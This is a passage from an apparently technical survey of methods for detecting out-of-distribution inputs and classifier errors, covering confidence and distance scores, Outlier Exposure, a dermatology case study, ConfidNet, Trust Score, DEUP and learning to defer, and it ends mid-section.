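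A density model can also be too detailed for its purpose. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If the data contain as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captured the breeds accurately would rate almost any dog as far more suspicious than a cat. Someone who wanted to flag other species would need a model that ignored breeds.

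### Scores read from the recommender

Developers can build a detector on what a classifier has already learned about which details matter for its task. Just before its output, a neural network represents each case as a list of numbers called features, written *h*. The last layer turns these into a raw output *z* for each label, and softmax turns the raw outputs into probabilities *p*. For each of the four common scores below, a higher value means the case is more suspicious.

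| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 − max pₖ, where pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ) |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zⱼ) |
| Mahalanobis distance | the smallest (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes *c* |
| Nearest neighbor | the distance from *h* to the features of the *k*-th closest training case |

Energy uses information that softmax discards. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives raw outputs of 10 and 4 for one case and 4 and −2 for another. The difference is 6 both times, so softmax confidence is 99.75% for both. But the energies are about −10 and −4, so the second case is more suspicious.

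The Mahalanobis score uses the formula from the apartment example with a separate average *μ_c* for each class, and takes the distance to the closest average. It assumes that each class forms an oval cloud of the same shape. The nearest-neighbor score doesn't assume this, but the detector has to store the features of its training cases and search them.

All four scores work with a classifier already in service, and none requires training a second neural network. They also avoid some problems with density models, which Nalisnick and colleagues suspected of capturing low-level statistics of images instead of their content. However, the detector is no longer fully separate from the classifier. If the classifier's features omit something, all four scores omit it too, and developers have to fit and calibrate the detector again each time they retrain the classifier.

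How serious this is depends on what has changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. In a **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not, as when a dog wears a raincoat. In a **semantic shift**, that relation changes, often because a new class appears, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox.

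Developers want the classifier to recognize the dog despite the raincoat, so they train it to ignore clothing, lighting and position. As Li and colleagues point out, this makes its predictions poorly suited to detecting such changes. A fully separate detector is not trained to ignore the raincoat and might flag it, whether or not that is useful. The classifier's features also need only contain what distinguishes cats from dogs, and a fox may resemble a dog in all of those respects.

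### The case that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that this problem has no simple fix, because a distance score measures only whether a case's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures only whether one of the classifier's own labels clearly outscores the others.

In one experiment, a network trained on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks labeled 95% of new photos correctly. When it was then given photos of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance in its features separated them from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish between them.

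A classifier with only three labels is easy to fault, so the researchers also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network and each OOD set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from OOD images using examples of both. Real detectors of this kind have no OOD examples to learn from. Even the oracles made errors on the harder sets, and the researchers call these errors irreducible because the features of the two groups overlap.

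"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores can follow curved boundaries, so they could in principle separate cases that the oracle cannot. But the best of the six scores tested was consistently worse than the oracle.

The second source of error is features that carry no information about the outliers in question. Suppose a foreign case is four standard deviations from normal on one feature and ordinary on all others. That one feature contributes 16 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If it is the only feature, the squared distances of normal cases average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the foreign case is easy to flag. With 512 independent features, they average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so the same 16 is only half a standard deviation and the foreign case is hard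 to distinguish from normal ones.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by summarizing the features as a smaller number of combinations and keeping however many worked best for a given OOD set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but choosing the combinations required examples of the outliers. When the researchers chose the best 32 for ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes, detection improved for those images but got worse for textures and for wild plants and animals. Textures and new kinds of objects differ from ordinary photos in different ways, so a combination that helps detect one can add only noise when detecting the other.

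Confidence scores are also unreliable for some images. Many ImageNet photos contain several objects, so a classifier may reasonably be unsure which one to name. Confidence scores separated these familiar photos from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also confident about many pictures of stripes, though "striped" is not one of their labels, and every confidence score the researchers tested performed close to chance on these pictures.

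The same thing happened with text. Li and colleagues used a BART model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, all four confidence scores also accepted at least 95% of pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than guessing. The same three labels apply to the captions, so the model may still have classified them correctly, and failing to detect that they were new may have done no harm.

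### What can be said in defense of these methods

One answer is that a classifier with varied training will have learned to tell dogs from cats. Li and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which larger networks and more varied training data reliably improved OOD detection, and their own results show the same. The figures below give the share of OOD images accepted when the softmax confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. DINOv2 is a network trained on a very large collection of internet images.

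| Network | New object classes (ImageNet-OOD) | Textures | Wild plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| Largest DINOv2 | 56% | 48% | 45% |

*Selected results from Li and colleagues.*

The larger network is clearly better, but it still accepts about half of the outliers. Even its oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the researchers say that performance on this set improves extremely slowly with network size. They also found a sudden jump in performance for networks whose earlier training included a larger version of ImageNet. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from that larger version, so they were not really new to these networks, which had already trained on similar ones.

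Others defend measures of **epistemic uncertainty**, which is uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. Developers often estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, hoping that the networks will agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Li and colleagues reply that with enough normal data, all the networks would give the same answer everywhere, even for outliers such as foxes. In a small test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, an approximate version of this method got worse at detecting outliers as the training data grew.

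This is a strong argument about unlimited data, but it is weaker for a developer who has 10,000 cases and does not expect many more. The critique as a whole has a similar limitation. The oracle shows how much a detector could gain from examples of the outliers it will face, but a developer without such examples cannot achieve that gain. Every detector fitted only to normal cases has to assume something about what abnormal ones look like, and proofs show that none can work for all possible outliers. Whether these detectors are useful in practice depends on how often the usual assumptions hold.

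### Twenty-one scores on 56 versions of one network

Researchers now compare detectors with shared test suites such as OpenOOD. These suites commonly separate "near" outliers, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones, which do not. When ImageNet is the familiar data, the near sets are usually SSB-Hard and NINCO, two collections of objects from other classes. The far sets include images of textures and of wild plants and animals.

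*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used OpenOOD to test 21 scores on 56 networks. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, but the training methods differed. The test images included near and far outliers, extreme outliers (handwritten digits and clothing), and artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

The kind of outlier explained the most variation in AUROC, 34%, and near outliers were the hardest to detect. The combination of score and training method explained the second most, 21%, which was far more than either explained alone. This share rose to 33% when the researchers left out the near outliers, on which all scores did poorly. A score that works well on one network may therefore do badly on another that has the same design and training images but was trained differently.

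The study also tested the common belief that a more accurate classifier makes a better detector. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38). But most of the networks in this range had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered images, so the pattern may reflect that method more than accuracy. Above 76%, the correlation was −0.08, too weak for accuracy to be a useful guide. The researchers link the decline to training techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images. These techniques compress the features and make raw outputs more alike, so familiar and OOD cases overlap more.

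Detectors fitted only to normal cases can behave differently from one another. GRAM, one of the scores they use, compares correlations among features in several layers of the network with those in the training data.

| Score | Errors vs. correct answers, familiar images | OOD images vs. familiar images answered correctly | OOD images vs. familiar images answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
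| Nearest neighbor | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

*AUROC across the 56 networks and four groups of outliers, from Krumpl and colleagues.*

Softmax confidence is a fair detector of errors, but it often confuses familiar images that the classifier gets wrong with out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. GRAM separates OOD images from familiar ones equally well whether the classifier gets the familiar ones right or wrong, and it provides no information about errors on familiar images. These results also count against the broadest version of the critique by Li and colleagues. An AUROC of 0.90 is far from reliable, but a score that reached it for both correctly and incorrectly classified images must be measuring something closer to novelty than to doubt about labels.

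No score was always best. SCALE, which rescales a case's features before computing a score such as energy, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, and GRAM's average rank was 6.5. But SCALE's results varied widely, and it did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, the network researchers normally use to develop and test new scores. GRAM lost less than two percentage points on average when the training method changed.

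Krumpl and colleagues advise developers with a standard network to choose from the top of the established rankings. For a network with more elaborate training, they recommend scores based on distances or on correlations among features, or a test on that network. They studied only one network design in detail, though a smaller test on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, supported their main findings.

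Their results may be somewhat better than a developer with only normal cases could expect. Several of the scores have adjustable settings, such as the number of neighbors, and the researchers chose these using a validation set that included OOD images. Such choices can affect which method performs best. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which variational autoencoders, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, beat a simple nearest-neighbor method only when known outliers were available for choosing the settings. A developer without outliers would have to rely on default settings, which Krumpl and colleagues warn are typically tuned to networks with standard training.

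## Detectors trained on examples of abnormal cases

A developer who has examples of abnormal cases can train a detector on them, instead of assuming what abnormal cases look like. The simplest version is a binary classifier trained to tell normal cases from a collection of outliers. It uses nothing from the recommender, so it is fully separate. The risk is that later outliers will be unlike the ones in the collection.

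### What a binary classifier learns

Suppose the training data contains as many outliers as normal cases. Around a case *x*, let *p_in* be the density of normal cases and *p_out* the density of the collected outliers. The classifier's output *q* is its probability that *x* is normal. Training minimizes the classifier's average loss, and cases near *x* contribute:

loss = −p_in log q − p_out log(1 − q)

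This is lowest where its slope is zero, which means p_in ÷ q = p_out ÷ (1 − q). Solving for *q* gives:

q = p_in ÷ (p_in + p_out)

So *q* is simply the share of normal cases among the training cases that resemble *x*.

Suppose *x* is a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and *p_in* is 0.02. If the collected outliers are mostly office buildings, *p_out* might be 0.001. Then *q* is 0.02 ÷ 0.021, or 0.95, and the detector accepts the apartment. If the apartment and the normal data stay the same but the outliers are mostly badly converted apartments, *p_out* might be 0.08. Then *q* is 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 0.20, and the detector flags it.

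The formula also helps explain why density models make poor detectors. If the outliers are random noise, with every image equally likely, *p_out* is constant and *q* ranks cases exactly as *p_in* does, so a density model ranks cases just as a detector trained on noise would. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) points out that learning to tell photos from noise is unlikely to teach a network much about photos of other things. The paper's binary classifier, trained to separate CIFAR-10 photos from noise, recognized noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other sets of images was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

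They then used real photos as the outliers, from a varied collection of about nine million called OpenImages.

| Outliers in the test | Separate binary classifier | Softmax confidence, no outliers in training |
|---|---|---|
| New photos from OpenImages | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| House numbers | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

*AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, from Bitterwolf and colleagues.*

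The binary classifier did very well on most outliers, but it was close to guessing on CIFAR-100, whose photos look similar to those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes. The recommender's own confidence detected these outliers far better. When the researchers swapped the two collections, treating CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the binary classifier's AUROC was 0.50.

### Outlier Exposure and its relatives

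Outliers can also go into the training of the recommender itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about outliers, and then flagged cases with low softmax confidence. For a classifier with *K* labels, the loss is:

loss = average over normal cases of [−log p_y] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ log p_k]

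Here *p_k* is the probability the classifier gives to label *k*, and *y* is the correct label. The first term is the usual loss for a classifier. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every label the same probability, 1/*K*, for an outlier. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the second term, and the researchers set it to 0.5 for images.

The test outliers were of kinds that were not in the training data. Training on outliers cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 35% to 10% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 66% to 14% for a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes. On text, training with Wikipedia sentences as the outliers raised the AUROC of a classifier of newsgroup posts from 0.83 to 0.98. The training outliers did not have to be similar to the test outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers got better at flagging emojis after exposure to ordinary photos.

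Outlier Exposure looks quite different from a binary classifier, but Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that it combines the same *q* with the classifier's confidence. With unlimited data, the confidence that results from the loss above is:

confidence = q × c + (1 − q) ÷ K

where *c* is the confidence the classifier should have if the case is known to be normal. Take ten labels and a *c* of 0.9. With the office buildings as outliers, *q* was 0.95 and the confidence would be 0.86. With the converted apartments, *q* was 0.20 and the confidence would be 0.26.

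The researchers found similar links for other methods. In the ideal case, energy scores trained with outliers and the output of an extra "none of these" label both rank cases by *q* alone. The methods also performed alike in practice, so a developer has little to gain from choosing one over another. The researchers compared Outlier Exposure, the extra label, and a binary classifier that shares a network with the recommender, using five combinations of normal data and training outliers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal cases, each method accepted between 18% and 20% of outliers on average, compared with 61% for softmax confidence from a model trained without outliers.

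Outlier Exposure and a binary classifier do differ in one kind of case. For example, one side of a one-euro coin is the same in every country, so a classifier that identifies the issuing country should give every country the same probability when shown a photo of that side. Outlier Exposure trains it to do the same for poker chips. The classifier then has equal confidence for the coin and the chip, although a binary classifier could easily tell them apart. This is a flaw in a novelty detector, but it is harmless if the purpose is to stop wrong recommendations, since any answer about the common side would be a guess.

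Outlier Exposure requires retraining the recommender, which may be impossible if another company owns it. In that case, a developer can train a separate binary classifier and use the formula to combine its *q* with the recommender's existing confidence, *c*. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The combination averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on seven sets of outliers, compared with 0.89 for the binary classifier and 0.92 for confidence alone. On CIFAR-100 it reached 0.90, no better than confidence alone, but it avoided the binary classifier's sharp drop in performance.

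### Collecting or making outliers

Other datasets are the easiest source of abnormal examples, and variety seems to matter more than size. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to some of the classes in CIFAR-100. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with thirty, and further classes barely helped. In another test, 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as a larger sample. A large but narrow collection can be nearly useless for detecting other kinds of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers as the training outliers for CIFAR-10. A binary classifier that shared the recommender's network then detected new house numbers perfectly, but its AUROC on OpenImages was 0.49, about what chance would give.

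The outliers must also not differ from the normal cases in a trivial way. If one set of apartment records gives floor area in square feet and the other in square meters, a binary classifier can separate them by the units and learn nothing about apartments. When Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank outlier images with a different resizing method from the one used for the normal images, the network separated the training data perfectly but failed to generalize to other outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same problem with text and got much better results after processing the outliers to look more like the normal data.

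Developers can also make synthetic outliers. The crudest method, damaging normal cases, works badly. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images, the classifier memorized the noise and became no better at detecting new outliers. They also tested an existing method in which a second network generates images that the classifier has difficulty assigning to a class. This raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.90. Further training with real photos as outliers raised it to 0.97. These generators date from 2018, and modern ones make far more realistic images, so the result is weak evidence of how well synthetic outliers could work now.

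A third source is the stream of cases that a deployed recommender receives. It contains the very outliers that the detector has to catch, but nobody has labeled them, and most of the stream is normal. Suppose a share *m* of the stream is abnormal. A binary classifier trained to separate known normal cases from the stream learns:

q = p_in ÷ (p_in + (1 − m) × p_in + m × p_out)

This value still falls as *p_out* ÷ *p_in* rises, so it ranks cases in the same order as a classifier trained on pure outliers. But the differences between cases are much smaller. If 10% of the stream is abnormal, the two values in the apartment example change from 0.95 and 0.20 to 0.52 and 0.43, so the detector needs much more data to learn the order reliably.

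A training procedure can deal with the mixture by making the detector flag as many cases in the stream as possible while flagging at most 5% of the known normal cases. Suppose the stream has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are abnormal (the detector's developer doesn't know which). The detector will flag at most about 45 of the 900 normal cases. To flag more than about 45 cases in total, it has to flag abnormal ones, so training it to flag as many as possible teaches it to find them.

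This stops working if normal cases have changed since the developer collected the known ones. Tamang and colleagues mention models of electricity demand, which fail as the climate changes and people adopt renewable energy. A detector trained to separate old records from the current stream would learn to flag ordinary days in the new conditions. Its false-alarm rate on the old records would still be 5%, so the calibration would not reveal the problem.

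### Rare skin conditions

Many diseases have too few recorded cases to train a classifier on, so medicine has a natural supply of outliers. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used photos from clinics in California and Hawaii that included 26 common skin conditions with at least 100 cases each and 199 rare ones, some with only one case. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted a classifier of the common conditions that could recognize when a patient had something else.

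The researchers split the rare conditions into three groups: 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. No condition appeared in more than one group, so the detector had to flag diseases that were not in its training data, using what it had learned from other rare diseases. The test contained 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 of rare ones.

Their method, **hierarchical outlier detection**, gives the classifier a separate label for each of the 68 rare training conditions, in addition to the 26 common ones. The suspicion score is the total probability of the 68 rare labels. A new disease may not look much like any one of them, but if eight of them get 5% each, the score is already 40%. The loss has two parts:

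loss = −log p(correct condition) − 0.1 × log p(correct group)

The "group" is either common or rare. When the condition is rare, the second part rewards the classifier for putting probability on any rare label, even the wrong one.

| Use of rare conditions in training | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence) | 0.721 | 69% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.729 | 68% |
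| One label for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 73% |
| 68 labels, without the group term | 0.783 | 76% |
| 68 labels, with the group term | 0.794 | 74% |

*Results from Roy and colleagues, averaged over five training runs.*

Outlier Exposure helped much less here than on photos of everyday things. Separate labels did better, perhaps because the 68 diseases have little in common for a single label to capture. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy on common conditions to 51% and the AUROC to 0.713, below the result without outliers.

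Detection improved with more training conditions. The AUROC was 0.731 with 17 rare conditions, 0.774 with 34 and 0.794 with all 68, and it had not leveled off. But the number of cases also rose at each step, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The best system averaged five models and reached 0.83. That is an improvement, but its false-positive rate was still 61% at a 95% true-positive rate. This means that when the system was set to misclassify only 5% of one group, it misclassified 61% of the other.

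*Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022) weighs these mistakes by assigning each a penalty. The penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis or for labelling a rare condition as a common one, and 0.5 for withholding an answer on a common condition. At every threshold, the new system had a lower penalty than the version with a single label for rare conditions. Roy and Ren call the penalties simplifications, and a clinic that considers a missed rare cancer far worse than a needless referral would use different numbers.

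The detector is part of the classifier in this design, so a clinic could not add it to a diagnostic system it had already bought. The test may be harder than real use, since real patients will sometimes have one of the 68 rare conditions from training. But all the photos came from the same group of clinics, so the test would not reveal misses and false alarms that different cameras at a new clinic could cause.

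### Training outliers that resemble the test

The detector scored 1.00 on new OpenImages photos but 0.59 on CIFAR-100. The OpenImages test was fair in the usual sense, because none of the photos were in the training data, but they came from the same collection as the training outliers. Anyone who tested the detector only on held-back outliers would wrongly conclude that it was perfect.

A subtler overlap affected much of the early research. The standard source of training outliers was 80 Million Tiny Images, the same collection that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image before training, but the remaining images still had the same origin as those in the test. The collection's creators later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures.

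Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both collections as outliers. With Tiny Images, Outlier Exposure separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.95. With OpenImages, it reached only 0.90, about the same as softmax confidence without any outliers. For a binary classifier that shared the recommender's network, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.68. The researchers attribute the better results with Tiny Images to its shared origin with CIFAR, but the networks also differed in some details of training, which may explain part of the drop.

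Choosing a detector's settings can also leak information about the test cases. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some earlier methods were tuned separately for each set of test outliers, which a developer can't do for outliers they haven't seen yet. They tuned their own method on a different set of outliers. Splitting the data by disease, as Roy and colleagues did for both training and tuning, guards against the same problem.

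*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) separated training outliers from test outliers more strictly. It treated each of 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart traces and motion recordings, in turn as the normal data. "Near" outliers came from other datasets of the same type, and "far" outliers came from datasets of other types. Detectors trained with far outliers were tested on near ones, and vice versa.

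The paper's own method trains a network to classify the normal series, using outliers to shape its features, and then uses a version of the Mahalanobis distance to flag abnormal cases.

| Outliers in training | Single measurements, near | Single measurements, far | Several measurements, near | Several measurements, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| The other kind | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
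| The other kind, blended with normal data | 12.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| The other kind, with Outlier Exposure instead | 72.6% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 69.3% |

*Share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal cases, from Lunardi and colleagues. The first three rows use their own method.*

Training on outliers of the wrong kind helped a little in three of the four tests and hurt in the fourth, where the training outliers were near ones, which were fewer and less varied. Blending these with normal data made up for this and gave a slightly better result than using no outliers. The extra training also lowered the F1 score for classifying normal series, from 0.83 to 0.79 on single measurements and from 0.82 to 0.81 on several.

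Outlier Exposure did very badly. It accepted 73% and 76% of near outliers, while softmax confidence from a network trained without outliers accepted 67% and 63%. Softmax confidence was already a poor detector on these datasets, so the failure may come from the score as much as from the training outliers. By contrast, Outlier Exposure produced large gains on photographs, where the training outliers were far more varied.

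## Detectors trained to predict the recommender's errors

A detector can also be trained on the recommender's mistakes. It can then learn to flag familiar cases that the recommender handles badly, which a novelty detector would miss.

### From marked answers to a score

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the recommender on labeled cases that were not in its training data.
2. Mark each output right or wrong.
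3. Train a second model to predict these marks from the case, the recommendation and, if available, the recommender's internal features.
4. Use the second model's output on new cases as the suspicion score.

The second model is a binary classifier that uses the recommender's wrong answers, instead of collected outliers, as one of its two classes. Given enough data, its output is the share of wrong answers among similar cases already marked right or wrong.

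The two-feature price formula, for example, ignores the number of bedrooms. Suppose the held-out sales include 100 apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula overprices 60 of them by more than 25%. If the developer counts errors that large as wrong, a detector that receives the bedroom count would give such apartments a score of about 0.6. It could also learn to flag common layouts if the formula regularly misprices them.

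The marked cases have to be new to the recommender because models do much better on cases they were trained on. For example, if a recommender is right on 95% of 10,000 held-out cases, the detector has 500 errors to learn from. If the recommender is right on 99.9% of 10,000 training cases, the detector has only 10, and it would also learn that errors are fifty times rarer than they are on new cases. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn in *DEUP* that training on such errors generally leads a detector to underestimate uncertainty on new cases.

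Holding cases back leaves fewer for training the recommender. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data into five parts and training five temporary versions of the recommender, each on four of the parts. Each version then supplies the marks for the part it did not train on, and the final recommender trains on all the data. However, the marks come from versions trained on a fifth less data, which may make somewhat different mistakes from the final recommender.

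### ConfidNet and the probability of the true label

Marking a recommendation right or wrong doesn't show how close the recommender came to the other answer. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a detector, ConfidNet, to predict instead the probability that a classifier gives to the true label.

Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives a photo of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Its softmax confidence is 0.6, but the true label gets only 0.3. If the true label gets more than 0.5, the classifier must be right, since no other label can have more. If it gets less than 0.1, the classifier must be wrong, since some other label must have more. Between those values, the classifier can be right or wrong. For example, a true label with 0.3 would have the highest probability if the other nine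 labels shared the rest equally. In practice, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the true-label probabilities of right and wrong answers.

Nobody knows the true label of a new case, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability. It is a small network of five layers that takes the classifier's internal features as input. Training minimizes:

loss = average of (ConfidNet's output − probability of the true label)²

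The classifier stays fixed during this training. The researchers then adjust a copy of its earlier layers to suit ConfidNet, so the classifier's answers don't change. A later paper on the method, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve it.

On CIFAR-10, training the same network on the detailed target instead of right-or-wrong marks slightly improved the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, from 48.0% to 49.9%.

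Contrary to the usual advice, Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images. When they held back 10% of the images for ConfidNet instead, the same measure fell on five of six combinations of dataset and network. For a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, it fell from 57% to 33%. The held-out tenth of that dataset had 6,000 images, and because the classifier was more than 97% accurate, it misclassified fewer than 180 of them. Holding images back helped very slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of training images but only 66% of held-out ones. Held-out cases are therefore useful only if they include enough errors, which requires many cases when the recommender is accurate.

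### The Trust Score and distances between labels

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, avoid the shortage of errors by using none. Their **Trust Score** compares a case with labeled examples of each class:

trust = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

A low Trust Score is a reason to doubt the classifier's label. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "ape", but the photo is at a distance of 5 from the nearest ape in the training data and 3 from the nearest bear. The Trust Score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the classifier had labeled the photo "bear", the score would be 5/3, or 1.7. Before measuring distances, the method can discard the most isolated examples of each class so that a single outlier does not affect the score. The method works with any classifier because it needs only the predicted label.

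Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five standard datasets with few features, using neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It consistently identified right and wrong answers more precisely than the classifier's own confidence. But the advantage shrank as they trained a classifier to higher accuracy, and the score gave little or no improvement on images. They describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

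They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. This is weaker than a guarantee about errors. If blurry photos of a certain kind show apes 60% of the time and bears 40%, the best possible classifier answers "ape" and is wrong 40% of the time.

The Trust Score is a ratio, so it also ignores how far a case is from the training data overall. Distances of 6 and 5 give the same score as distances of 60 and 50, so a meerkat unlike any ape or bear in the training data could pass. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) keeps more of this information by training its detector on the classifier's probabilities and the case's similarity to its nearest neighbors in every class.

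### DEUP and the size of the error

For recommendations that are numbers, a detector can predict how large the error will be. Lahlou and colleagues call their method DEUP, for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. It trains a second model on the errors that the recommender makes on held-out cases. With squared errors, the quantity to predict has two parts:

expected squared error = variance of true values + (prediction − true average)²

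Suppose apartments of a certain kind sell for $900,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $150,000, and the formula prices them at $1,100,000. In thousands of dollars, the expected squared error is 150² + 200² = 250², so the typical error is $250,000.

DEUP then subtracts an estimate of the first part, which more data about the same features could not reduce. This leaves the $200,000 by which the formula misses the average. That figure is useful for deciding where to collect more data, which was the researchers' main interest. A buyer deciding whether to trust the price would care more about the full $250,000, which a detector can report by skipping the subtraction.

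Lahlou and colleagues compare their approach with the common one of training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. These differences can reveal errors caused by too little data, but not errors that all the models share. For example, five price formulas fitted to different sales, all without a term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, might give similar prices for the three-bathroom apartment that are all far too high. A detector trained on actual errors can learn to predict this shared error if the held-out sales include similar apartments.

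The researchers tested DEUP on real data, in a task of predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. DEUP's predicted errors correlated better with the actual errors than several alternatives did. An ensemble of models consistently underestimated its own uncertainty.

### Rejectors trained together with the recommender

Developers can also train the detector and the recommender at the same time. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed this in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), with one function that predicts and another, the rejector, that determines whether to withhold the prediction. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) gives the loss that training is meant to minimize. The loss is 1 for an accepted wrong answer, 0 for an accepted right answer, and a fixed amount *c* for a rejection.

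If *c* is 0.1, the best policy is to reject every case with more than a 10% chance of error. If the recommender's probabilities were exactly right, a threshold on its confidence would do this, and the rejector would add nothing. Joint training can help when the recommender is too simple to be accurate on all cases, because it can fit the recommender to the cases that the rejector will accept.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) cites earlier work showing that the method's original training losses could not guarantee the best policy with more than two labels, even with unlimited data. Simple confidence methods sometimes did better in practice.

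Joint training also makes the detector hard to separate from the recommender, according to the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* adds that a change in the penalty for rejecting a recommendation usually means retraining the detector. If the detector instead produces a score that estimates the chance of error, the developer only has to move the threshold.

### Learning to defer

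A fixed cost *c* is the same for every flagged case, but if flagged cases go to a person, the benefit of flagging depends on how well that person would handle each one. **Learning to defer** takes this into account. Mozannar and Sontag show that, if only errors matter, the best policy is to defer to the person when they are at least as likely as the recommender to be right.

Asking a person also takes time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a cost with a charge for this. In its simplest form, the policy becomes:

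defer if recommender's chance of error > person's chance of error + charge for asking

Suppose the penalty for deferring to a radiologist is 0.02. On a blurry X-ray, the recommender has a 30% chance of error and the radiologist 40%, so the system keeps the recommendation. On a clear X-ray of a rare condition, the recommender has a 5% chance of error and the radiologist 1%, so the system defers. A detector that considered only the recommender's errors would rank the blurry X-ray above the clear one for deferral.

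One way to build such a system is to train the recommender as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two probabilities. This requires a record of the person's past decisions on cases with known answers. Mozannar and Sontag instead trained a single network with "defer" as an extra label. For each case, the loss is:

loss = −log p(correct label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

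With unlimited data, the network's outputs are proportional to each label's chance of being correct and the person's chance of being correct. If the most likely label has a 70% chance and the person has a 60% chance, the network gives the label 0.7 ÷ 1.6 = 0.44 and "defer" 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.38, so it keeps its own answer.

In an experiment with artificial data and very simple models, the extra-label method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing separate probabilities. A simple model trained alone is fitted to all the cases, including those that the person would get right anyway. The extra-label method also did better when data was scarce. With only 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who recognized five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, it reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for comparing separate probabilities.

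A more realistic test used the answers of about fifty online workers for each CIFAR-10 test image. It simulated an average worker by drawing one of these answers at random, and the drawn answer was right about 95.2% of the time.

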